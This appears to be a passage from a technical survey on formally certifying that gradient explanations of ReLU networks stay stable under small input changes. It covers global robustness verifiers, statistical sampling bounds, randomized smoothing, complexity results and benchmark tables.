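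For a ReLU network, the search can be exact. Mixed-integer linear programming optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. This s is also the unit's slope, so the backward pass needs no further whole-number variables. It does multiply s by the derivative J that arrives from the layer above, and a product isn't linear. But if J lies between L and U, four linear inequalities force a new variable p to equal sJ:

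Ls ≤ p ≤ Us
J − U(1 − s) ≤ p ≤ J − L(1 − s)

If s is 0, the first line makes p zero. If s is 1, the second makes p equal to J.

The second copy of the network doubles the exponent in the worst-case running time. With 20 unstable neurons in each copy, the number of combinations rises from about a million to about a trillion.

Researchers have developed this approach for predictions under the name global robustness. Verifiers check that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class, but they exempt inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. Without this exemption, no useful classifier would pass, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

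Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the lowest confidence threshold such that no permitted perturbation changes the class of any input at or above it. It uses two copies of the network and keeps lower and upper bounds on the threshold, so a user who stops it early still gets a range that contains the threshold.

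Two techniques make it practical to include the second copy. VHAGaR looks for units whose states in the two copies are linked. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, every unit that doesn't receive that pixel has the same state in both copies, so one variable can replace two. VHAGaR also attacks thousands of inputs at once to find a good starting value. In tests on two of the networks, the two techniques together made VHAGaR about 79 times faster.

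The table shows results for perturbations that change every pixel by up to ε. Confidence is a percentage of the highest value the network reaches on any input, averaged over pairs of classes. A range means the search hadn't closed the gap for every pair within the three-hour limit.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Safe confidence | Highest confidence in the dataset | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
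| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 4 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 24 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 min |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 5 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 min |

A guarantee over all inputs can be of little use for realistic ones. At ε = 0.1, the smallest network is safe only above about 80% confidence, but its confidence on the dataset's images never exceeds 73%. These figures are averages, so results may be better for some pairs of classes. For the largest network, the guarantee covers the images with confidence between 25% and 42%.

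*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exact search with bound propagation and splitting. Its tool, TwoSafe, tracks three sets through the network: the possible values in each of the two copies, and the possible differences between them. Each set is a zonotope, the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre, with each vector multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1.

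For one feature between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, the pair starts as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b
x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c

where a, b and c each lie between −1 and 1. The difference is 0.05(b − c), which never exceeds 0.1 in size, and the two formulas produce exactly the pairs in the domain that are within 0.1 of each other. Splitting is also safe. If the verifier splits a at zero, one half covers inputs from 0 to 0.55 and the other covers inputs from 0.45 to 1. The halves overlap by ε, so every pair of neighbours lies entirely within at least one of them. Cutting the inputs of both copies at 0.5 would instead lose the pairs that straddle the cut.

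Tracking the difference between the two copies directly gives a tighter bound because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. In the two-input network with ε = 0.01 and both features between 0 and 1, z₁ and z₂ each change by at most 0.02 between neighbours, so y₁ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂) changes by at most 0.08. Computing separate intervals for the two copies puts y₁ between 0 and 5 in each, which only bounds the difference by 5.

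The best earlier verifier for this kind of property had handled networks with up to 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on larger ones, including a particle classifier from CERN, a network that issues collision warnings to aircraft, and one that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors. The required confidence is a minimum predicted probability for the class. One version of the property applies when the first input reaches that minimum, and the other applies only when both inputs do.

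| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Required confidence | First input confident | Both confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved, 58 s |
| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Aircraft | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timed out | Proved, 6,914 s |
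| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |

A proof over a whole domain can be possible even for a network with 561 inputs. TwoSafe proved all its results for the activity network, which has that many, without splitting, so the covering count did not matter. But the network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which helps verification, and each input ranges from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.01 is only 1/200 of the range. The aircraft results are weaker than they look because they cover a small part of the input space, and TwoSafe found no input there that reaches the required confidence. The proofs may therefore hold only because there are no inputs to which they apply. The hardest of them took 168,798 splits.

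These results don't carry over directly to the gradients of ReLU networks. In the example above, the number entering z₂ changes by at most 0.02 between neighbours. If it is 0.01 at one input and −0.01 at the other, the outputs of z₂ differ by only 0.01, but its slopes are 1 and 0. Tracking the difference guarantees equal slopes only where the number entering the unit is more than 0.02 away from zero, because the unit must then be in the same state in both copies. Softplus units are easier to handle because their slopes change gradually, so the bounds on the gradient's change shrink along with ε.

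### Exempting inputs near a jump

Athavale and colleagues justify their weaker, two-sided property with a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. If the user rejects every prediction below 80%, the wrong label does no harm. Only the one-sided property counts this pair as a violation. In both cases the exemption is easy to apply, because one run of the network gives its confidence.

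A ReLU gradient needs an exemption for a similar reason, since it can jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close. Confidence in the prediction is the wrong criterion for this exemption, because the gradient can jump even where confidence is high. At (0.5, 0.5), the two-input network gives class 1 a probability of 95%, but each component of the gradient of y₁ jumps by 3 across the diagonal there.

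The natural counterpart to confidence is an input's distance to the nearest boundary where a hidden unit switches. If we exempt every input within ε of such a boundary, the domain certificate holds trivially with δ = 0, because each remaining input has the same gradient as every point within ε of it. The only useful information is how many inputs remain, and often there are none. In the MNIST network that Lee and colleagues measured, the exemption would cover all 10,000 test images at ε = 0.01.

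A more useful exemption covers only inputs close to a large jump. In the earlier example, with both features between 0.1 and 1, the gradient of y₂ jumps by 6 across the diagonal x₁ = x₂ but only by 3 across the line x₁ = 3x₂. With ε = 0.01, exempting inputs within 0.01 of the diagonal removes 4.4% of the domain and lowers the smallest valid δ from 6 to 3. If a pair is exempt when either input is close to the diagonal, a margin of 0.005 is enough and removes only 2.2% of the domain.

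Such a certificate isn't trivial in a deep network, because many units may switch within one ball and their small jumps can add up to more than δ. It should state what share of the domain is exempt, since otherwise a network with unstable explanations could be certified with almost the whole domain exempt. It is also harder to use than its counterpart for predictions. In the example, comparing x₁ with x₂ shows whether an input is exempt, but in a deep network, checking whether a large jump lies within ε of an input can be as hard as computing a ball certificate for that input.

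### Which inputs belong in the domain

The box of all possible images is easy to specify, but almost everything in it is noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because restricting the property to meaningful inputs would require a formal description of them, which rarely exists. A proof over the box still holds for realistic images, since the box contains them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may be a pair of noise images that no user would submit.

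For tabular data, a few rules can exclude many impossible inputs, such as a loan applicant who has worked for more years than they have been alive. Rules like this are linear, so they can go directly into a mixed-integer program and the domain stays convex. Features that take only whole-number values need separate treatment. If gender is coded as 0 or 1 and ε is below 1, no two neighbours differ in gender, so the certificate doesn't compare the explanations for otherwise identical men and women.

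For images, certifying a whole domain requires a model of what a realistic image looks like. One option is to place an image generator in front of the network, as in one benchmark from the yearly verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark's generator as taking five numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings, and producing a camera image from which a second network estimates the distance. The verifier therefore splits a five-dimensional space, even though the image has a thousand pixels or more.

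A domain certificate for explanations could use the same construction, with the gradient still taken with respect to the pixels. It would have to define neighbours by comparing the images, because two nearly identical images may come from very different settings of the five numbers. It would not cover images that the generator can't produce.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead describes realistic inputs with a probabilistic program, which takes a class label and generates a new example of that class through a series of random choices, some of which depend on earlier ones. Experts decide which choices to include and how they depend on each other, and the remaining parameters are learned from data. The result is a probability distribution rather than a set with a definite boundary, so it suits statistical tests better than proofs.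 Any guarantee is relative to the program, so it doesn't cover left-handed writers if the program never generates left-handed writing.

### What current tools can express

Version 2.0 of the query language VNN-LIB can express the two-copy problem directly. The user supplies a network that computes the gradient, applies it to two inputs x and x′, limits the difference between them, and asks for a pair whose gradients differ by more than δ.

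The 2026 competition was the first to use this version. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track were available in it, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in it. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the new files but fell back to version 1.0 when files contained constructs they didn't support. PyRAT, which came third in both tracks, used zonotopes that track relations between several inputs and networks, much as TwoSafe does.

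Some of the competition's benchmarks already contain parts of a domain certificate for gradients. One requires a proof over the entire state space of a control system with two to six variables, though the property applies to each state separately. Another covers networks that manage computer systems, and some of its properties require the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output.

Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the competition's 30 benchmarks, and none of those 23 concerns explanations. The other seven have no description yet, but their names refer to tasks such as malware classification, object detection and cruise control. A tool's rank in the competition is therefore weak evidence of how well it would bound the difference between two gradients.

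### Testing a random sample

If a proof over the whole domain is out of reach, a random sample can still give an upper bound on how common failures are. Suppose a share p of all inputs would fail a test. The probability that 1,000 independently chosen inputs all pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.3%. So if all 1,000 pass, p is at most about 0.3% with 95% confidence. In general, if n inputs all pass, the upper bound on p at the same confidence is about 3/n.

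| Result | Upper limit on the failing share, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of 1,000 pass | 0.30% |
| 999 of 1,000 pass | 0.47% |
| 30,000 of 30,000 pass | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 of 3,000,000 pass | 0.0001% |

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features, so it works as well for images as for a network with two inputs. It requires that the sample come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive, and that nobody used the sample to train the network or to choose δ.

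The meaning of the result depends on the test. If an input passes only when a sound verifier finds a ball certificate for it, then for at least 99.7% of inputs, the gradient everywhere in the ball is within δ of its value at the centre. If an input passes when one random neighbour has a similar gradient, the result covers only random neighbours. The first test is much slower, but it makes the sample useful against an attacker who can alter an input slightly but can't choose it.

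Neither test gives any information about the worst input. A sample can miss every ball that contains a jump even though the domain certificate fails, as in the one-input example f.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how much sampling can miss. For the 2,077-neuron MNIST network at ε = 0.05, they searched for attacks around 70,000 dataset images. The most confident prediction changed by any attack they found had 12% of the highest possible confidence. The exact search found predictions at 25% that an attack could change. Anyone relying on the sample would have thought predictions between 12% and 25% were safe.

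Li and colleagues draw inputs from their probabilistic program and, for each one, sample the surrounding ball to estimate what share of it receives a different prediction. An input passes if this share is below a threshold t, and they plot the proportion of inputs that pass against t. Estimating this proportion to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 inputs by the standard bound.

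The inner level is harder because the share of bad neighbours may be tiny. If it is one in a billion, ordinary sampling will almost never find one. Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which keeps the perturbed inputs that come closest to changing the prediction, generates variations of them, and repeats with a stricter cut-off until some do change it. They run this slow method on only some of the inputs and use the results to correct a quicker estimate for the rest. For gradients, the distance between g(x) and g(x′) could measure closeness. However, this distance may stay at zero until a unit switches and then jump, leaving no intermediate values for the cut-offs.

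### Smoothed explanations and trust regions

Randomized smoothing replaces the explanation with one that is easier to certify. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) adapted it from classification to saliency maps in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. They make many copies of an image, add random noise with standard deviation σ to each, compute a saliency map with values between 0 and 1 for each noisy copy, and average the maps. An attacker who changes the image by a small Euclidean distance ρ hardly changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so the average also hardly changes.

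Suppose that one pixel has an average of v. It stays ahead of every pixel whose average is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) − 2ρ/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, a pixel at 0.90 stays ahead of all pixels up to 0.75. From such comparisons, Levine and colleagues compute how many of the K most important pixels are certain to remain among the top K.

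In practice the average comes from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. For a typical ImageNet photograph with 50 copies, the margin of error is 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the certificate useless. With 8,192 copies the margin falls to 0.031, but ordinary gradient maps still gave no useful guarantee. Levine and colleagues obtained one by setting the largest values in each map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. They tested a small distance, ρ = 0.03, which changes each of the photograph's 150,528 values by a fiftieth of one grey level if spread evenly over them.

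*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also reduces each map to ones and zeros but certifies every pixel separately. It guarantees that a pixel marked as important or unimportant keeps that mark under every perturbation up to a given Euclidean length. The method treats the network and the explanation method as black boxes, so it works for many explanations besides gradients.

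Both certificates apply to a single image, because they depend on the averages at that image. But the argument behind them also gives a bound for a whole domain. If the values in each map lie between 0 and 1, the exact average for any pixel differs by at most 2Φ(ρ/2σ) − 1 between any two images within ρ of each other. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.12 for every network, and computing it requires no verifier. It applies only to the smoothed explanation, which describes the network's average behaviour on noisy copies of an image, so the original gradient can still jump.

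*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for the largest box around an input in which the input's original explanation still meets a quality standard, such as predicting the model's output accurately enough. The search queries the model at sampled points, so the guarantee is probabilistic. A gradient may pass even if the model's gradient changes elsewhere in the box, provided that the original one still predicts the output well. This is a sensible test for someone who wants to reuse an explanation for similar cases, but each box belongs to one input, and covering a domain takes as many boxes as before.

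## How region size and the threshold δ change the difficulty

A region certificate can take a fraction of a second or run out of time after hours. Which of these happens depends mostly on where δ falls among three numbers. For a region T and one feature of the explanation, they are:

- a(T), the *attack value*: the largest difference between two gradients that an attack has found in T
- δ*(T), the *true spread*: the largest difference that exists in T
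- b(T), the *quick bound*: the largest difference that one pass of bound propagation allows

The largest difference an attack finds, a, can't exceed the true maximum δ*, and a sound quick bound b can't be below it, so a ≤ δ* ≤ b. If δ is below a, the attack has already refuted the certificate. If δ is at least b, the quick bound proves it. Values of δ between a and b take the most computation, because the verifier has to split the problem or call an exact solver. In that range, the claim is false if δ is below δ*, and the verifier has to find a better counterexample than the attack did. Otherwise the claim is true, and the verifier has to tighten the bound to prove it.

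For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) between −1 and 2, a and δ* are both 1, and interval bounds give b = 2. The claim is refuted immediately for δ = 0.5, proved after one split for δ = 1.5, and proved immediately for δ = 2.5.

An attack can report a false change in the gradient because PyTorch, a machine learning library, sets the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero to 0. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This function equals x everywhere, so its gradient is always 1, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. An attack that landed there would report a change of 1 when the true change is 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost all ReLU networks are free of this problem, and recomputing the gradient at slightly shifted inputs guards against it in the others.

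### Moving δ towards the true spread

Changing δ moves the claim along the scale but leaves all three numbers where they are. The search usually gets longer as δ approaches δ* from above, because the bounds must be tighter. A staircase made of eight copies of f shows this:

F(x) = f(x) + f(x − 1) + … + f(x − 7), for x between −1 and 8.

Its gradient alternates between 0 and 1, so the true spread is still 1. It has 16 hidden units, all of them unstable on this region, and interval bounds put the gradient between −8 and 8. The table shows the smallest number of pieces into which a verifier must cut the region to prove each δ with interval bounds:

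| δ | Pieces needed |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 |
| Below 1 | None: two sampled gradients refute the claim |

The hardest true claim to prove is δ = 1, while claims with δ just below 1 are false and take no effort to refute. Proving δ = 1 takes nine pieces, made by cutting exactly where each copy of f levels off, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 7.5. In this example, halving δ at most doubles the work, because there is one input and the kinks lie along a line. The 16 units could in theory have 65,536 combinations of states, but only 17 occur.

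The difficulty also depends on what the verifier splits. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study the output version of a domain certificate, which requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have outputs at most δ apart. They run two copies of the network and split on which copy has the larger input to a given unit, instead of on whether the unit is on. In tests on 817 problems, this solved more than splitting individual units did, although the method is still incomplete.

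The same split would help with gradients. A ReLU's slope never falls as its input rises, so if x is larger than x′, each ReLU slope in f is at least as large at x as at x′. Both slope differences then lie in [0, 1], so the gradient difference lies in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], compared with [−2, 2] without the split. The case where x′ is larger is symmetric, so the verifier can skip it. The split gives the exact spread of f on any region that contains both kinks, and it lowers the bound for the staircase from 16 to 8. Deeper networks would gain less because their slopes are multiplied together.

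### Enlarging the region

A larger region that contains T also contains every pair of inputs in T, so the true spread can't decrease, and the best pair an attack found in T is still available. Interval bounds can't shrink either. They usually grow faster than the true spread because more neurons become unstable and the verifier treats their slopes as independent.

| Region for f | True spread | Quick bound | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1.5 | δ = 2.5 |
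|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 2 | 0 | 0 | Proved at once | Proved at once | Proved at once |
| 0.1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | Refuted at once | Proved at once | Proved at once |
| −1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | Refuted at once | One split | Proved at once |
| −1,000 to 1,000 | 1 | 2 | Refuted at once | One split | Proved at once |

Only the change from the second row to the third makes a claim harder to settle. The true spread stays the same, but the first unit, ReLU(x), also becomes unstable.

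No published experiment seems to fill in such a table for the gradient explanations of a trained network. Wicker and colleagues come closest, with an MNIST plot of the certified change, divided by the size of the gradient, against the radius. The plot marks the fixed threshold of 2.0, but it shows averages over images, so readers can't tell how many images would pass at another threshold. Their test on chest X-rays shows that the gap between attack results and certified bounds can be wide. At a radius of 0.025, attacks on an ordinarily trained network mostly failed to move the explanation into a corner of the image, yet the bounds could not rule out success.

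The closest measurements of the effect of region size come from Shi and colleagues. For a network with three layers, 64 units per hidden layer and 16 inputs, they bounded the largest sum of absolute derivatives in boxes of four sizes around one input. They measured the size of the gradient rather than its change, but the three numbers work in the same way. The exact solver is Jordan and Dimakis's, and the last row is a bound that ignores the region.

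| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 15.49 (8 s) | 15.71 (404 s) | 102.64 (stopped at 1,000 s) | 244.47 (stopped at 1,000 s) |
| Linear relaxation | 15.49 (4 s) | 16.00 (5 s) | 17.45 (6 s) | 40.34 (6 s) |
| Linear relaxation with splitting | 15.49 (5 s) | 15.82 (14 s) | 16.30 (14 s) | 32.70 (60 s) |
| Semidefinite bound | 27.27 (93 s) | 27.27 (93 s) | 27.27 (93 s) | 27.27 (93 s) |

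At ε = 0.01 the quick bound is exact. At 0.1 the true value is between 15.71 and 16.30. The lower limit is the value at 0.01, which still applies because the larger box contains the smaller one. At 0.2 the true value is between 15.71 and 27.27, so increasing the radius twentyfold widens the range of possible values from 0 to 11.6.

From these results one can work out what happens to a claim that the sum never exceeds some limit C:

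| Limit C | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.6 | Proved, 4 s | False, 404 s | False | False |
| 15.8 | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 404 s | Unknown | Unknown |
| 18 | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 6 s | Unknown |
| 30 | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 6 s | Proved, 93 s |

At ε = 0.05, lowering the threshold δ from 18 to 15.8 makes the proof about 75 times slower. At ε = 0.2, only the method that ignores the region produces a proof, because the linear relaxation is then looser than a bound for the whole input space. Jordan and Dimakis's exact solver gives a valid upper bound whenever the user stops it, but when it was stopped early here, that bound was up to six times larger than the one linear relaxation produced in six seconds.

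These figures describe one small network at one input. They show that the cost can rise this steeply, not that it usually does.

### When the bound stops growing

A ReLU's slope range can only be 0, 1 or [0, 1], so the interval bound grows in steps as neurons become unstable. Once every neuron is unstable, the bound saturates, meaning it can't grow any further.

The saturated bound has a simple formula. Write |W| for the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. For feature i, the quick bound on the spread levels off at

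bᵢ = (|w| · |Wₙ| · … · |W₁|)ᵢ,

where w holds the output weights and W₁ to Wₙ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers. To see why, start with an output weight w. Multiplying it by a slope in [0, 1] gives a range from 0 to w, with width |w|. Multiplying a range by a further weight scales its width by the size of that weight, and adding ranges adds their widths. The ranges always include zero, so multiplying them by another slope in [0, 1] changes nothing.

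For f this gives 1 + 1 = 2. For the gradient of y₁ in the two-input network, it gives 4 for each feature. The bound for boxes centred on (0.51, 0.50) then has only three levels:

| Half-width of the box | Unstable units that matter | Quick bound | True spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 to 0.505 | z₂ | 3 | 3 |
| Above 0.505 | z₁, z₂, z₃ | 4 | 4 |

A user who can accept δ = 3 can enlarge the box a hundredfold at no cost, and a user who can accept δ = 4 can certify the whole plane in a single pass. (This covers negative inputs too, where the gradient can also be (0, 0) or (3, −3).)

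Any δ at or above the saturated bound holds for every pair of inputs, and proving this takes one chain of matrix multiplications. For a smaller δ, the saturated bound is not enough, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases, with more activation regions to rule out when the input region is larger.

The saturated bound is rarely this small in a deep network. If each unit has 256 incoming weights with an average size of 0.05, each additional hidden layer multiplies the bound by about 13. Whole-domain results such as the one Wicker and colleagues obtained on MNIST therefore depend on training that keeps the bounds small.

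### Worst-case cost

Good software can often avoid checking most of the 2ᵏ activation patterns that k unstable neurons allow, but hardness results show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do so for every network. These results concern the Lipschitz constant, which for a network with one output is the largest gradient norm, so they must be adapted before they apply to δ.

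Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number, even with one hidden layer. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. The hypothesis is the conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, has no algorithm much faster than exhaustive search.

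*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) goes further by showing that, for networks with two hidden layers, approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard. The proof passes the output of a network N with one hidden layer through another ReLU. ReLU(N(x)) has a Lipschitz constant above zero exactly when N(x) is positive for some input, and deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard.

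The same construction shows that deciding whether δ* = 0 over the whole input space is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. ReLU(N(x)) is never negative. If its gradient were the same nonzero vector everywhere, its graph would be a tilted plane, which drops below zero somewhere. So unless the function is constant, its gradient takes at least two values and δ* is above zero. Approximating δ* within any factor is also NP-hard, because such an approximation would distinguish zero from a positive number.

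The problem is easier with few inputs, but it quickly gets harder as inputs are added. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, *Parameterized Hardness* also proves that for one hidden layer, the exponent in the running time must grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) studies networks with positive output weights, whose outputs are convex functions. It cites exact algorithms for the underlying geometric problem that take on the order of nᵈ⁻¹ steps for n units and d inputs. With 100 units, that is about 100 steps for two inputs, 10⁸ for five and 10³⁸ for twenty.

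The choice of measure can remove the difficulty. Suppose a convex network has one hidden layer, and the claim limits each feature's derivative separately over the whole input space. Raising feature i far enough switches on every unit that receives it with a positive weight and switches off every unit that receives it with a negative weight, so the derivative reaches its maximum. Lowering the feature far enough brings the derivative to its minimum. The saturated bound is therefore exact for each feature, even though the gradient's largest Euclidean length is hard to compute for the same network.

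### Tests with known answers

Worst-case theorems don't show how often hard cases arise for a verifier. Ordinary benchmarks give limited information about this, because when a verifier runs out of time, nobody knows whether the claim it was checking was true. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building networks for which they can prove the answer, then making the problems gradually harder without changing it. All the claims they test are about the networks' predictions, not explanations.

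In one family, the output contains pairs of units that contribute ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b larger than c. The difference is never negative, but a verifier that treats the two units as independent can't prove this. The function f is one such pair, with b = 0 and c = −0.5, and its gradient bounds are loose for the same reason. Another family uses pairs in which at least one unit is always on. A third uses a radius slightly below the exact radius, computed in advance, at which the prediction first changes.

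Troxell and colleagues gave five leading verifiers 600 seconds for each problem. The table shows how many they answered correctly:

| Type of problem | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs built like f | 36 of 46 | 34 of 46 | 35 of 46 | 36 of 46 | 31 of 46 |
| Pairs with one unit always on | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 | Not supported |
| Radius just below the exact limit | 19 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 27 of 31 | 19 of 31 | 24 of 31 |

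All of these claims are true, so each failure is a limitation of the verifier, not the network. No tool is best throughout. Even α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, failed on 10 of the 46 problems built from pairs like f, where a person can see the reason for the answer in one line of algebra.

Some failures were wrong answers rather than timeouts. When the radius was 0.999 times the exact limit, several verifiers reported counterexamples to true claims, mostly because of their numerical tolerances. In a separate test with false claims, Troxell and colleagues found that a bug made one popular verifier certify some of them; the developers have since fixed the bug. Setting δ exactly to the true spread in a gradient certificate, such as δ = 1 for f, risks the same errors from numerical tolerances.

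To explain why a problem is hard, they estimate five quantities:

- the smallest margin by which the claim holds at any sampled input
- how much of that margin interval bounds lose
- the share of unstable neurons
- the number of clearly different gradients among the samples
- how many features the gradient is spread over, measured as the squared sum of its absolute entries divided by the sum of their squares

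The last quantity is 1.8 for the gradient (4, −2) and 2 for (1, 1). It matters because a verifier can use splitting to isolate a few sensitive features, but not a thousand. In their results, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts when the gradient was concentrated on few features, so the number of unstable neurons alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

The first two quantities carry over directly to a claim about δ. The sampled margin is δ − a, and interval bounds lose b − a of it, so the relative loss is

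(b − a) / (δ − a), for δ above a.

If this ratio is at most 1, the quick bound proves the claim. For f on the region from −1 to 2, the ratio is 0.67 at δ = 2.5, 2 at δ = 1.5 and 10 at δ = 1.1. A user can compute it before starting a long search. A very high ratio suggests that the time would be better spent trying a slightly larger δ or a smaller region.

Troxell and colleagues also note that attacks often disprove false claims about predictions quickly, so *a* is usually close to the true limit and most hard cases are true claims. This may be less true for ReLU gradients, because an attack has no slope to follow inside an activation region and may stop well short of δ*.

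### Attention heads as the region grows

Certificates for language models show the effect of region size at a larger scale, though for attention and not for input gradients. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues ran their test of attention heads in GPT-2 small at three radii. The test has no δ, so only the region varies. The table shows the share of 60 sentences in which each of four heads in the first layer provably keeps giving the same word the most attention:

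| Head | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 47% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

When the radius doubled from 0.001 to 0.002, head 0.10 went from passing almost always to never passing. Heads 0.10 and 0.1 differ dramatically at ε = 0.0005 but not at ε = 0.002, so a study that reported only one radius could reach either conclusion. The method still worked at the larger radius, because two other heads, 0.3 and 0.4, jointly passed there in 54 of the 60 sentences. These regions are small, since by the paper's calibration, ε between 0.001 and 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word.

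A failed proof doesn't mean that the head's attention actually moves. For several models, Zhang and colleagues also ran attacks, which makes it possible to separate the refuted cases from the undecided ones:

| Model and layer | ε | Proved | Refuted by attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 27.3% | 2.5% |
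| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 21.9% | 30.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 9.1% | 49.8% |

The undecided share rises from 2.5% to 30.2% one layer deeper in the same model, at the same radius. The choice of verifier matters just as much. The proved share for the second layer of GPT-2 small falls to 26.9% with plain intervals and to 0.2% with the linear method CROWN. The attacks give a refuted share of 21.9% in every case, so the undecided share would be 51% with plain intervals and 78% with CROWN.

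The second-layer results are also weaker than proofs, because they rely on a sampled estimate of an approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests, which supports the results but doesn't prove them. The first-layer results don't depend on sampling.

These models also have a form of saturation. Their layer normalisation rescales each vector to a fixed length, which limits how large any entry can get. For any ε, the range of each output of such a layer is at most 2|γ|√(d − 1) wide, where d is the number of entries and γ is a learned scale factor. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this bound is about 55|γ|, which is far too wide to be useful for most claims.

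### Choosing and reporting δ

Stability is easiest to certify when δ is so large that it rules out nothing. A sensible δ depends on how the explanation will be used. If an applicant will learn only whether a higher income helps or hurts, δ has to be small enough to guarantee the sign of the derivative with respect to income. If they will see the five most important features, δ has to be small enough to guarantee that list.

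An absolute δ suits outputs with a fixed meaning, such as a price or a dose. A δ relative to the size of the gradient makes it easier to compare networks whose scores have different scales, but it breaks down where the original gradient is close to zero, because even a tiny change is then relatively large. A relative δ can also allow a gradient to reverse completely. The change is then exactly twice as long as the original gradient, so the limit of 2.0 that Wicker and colleagues chose by eye doesn't exclude a reversal, though a limit below 1 would.

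Some researchers limit the change in the explanation divided by the distance between the inputs, rather than limiting the change itself to a fixed δ. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds a drawback in each approach. A fixed δ allows the explanation to jump within the region. Limiting the rate of change prevents jumps, but it also makes explanations insensitive to small input changes that alter the prediction, which is when a reader would most want a different explanation. ReLU gradients also exceed any limit on the rate wherever they jump, so a fixed δ is usually the only practical choice.

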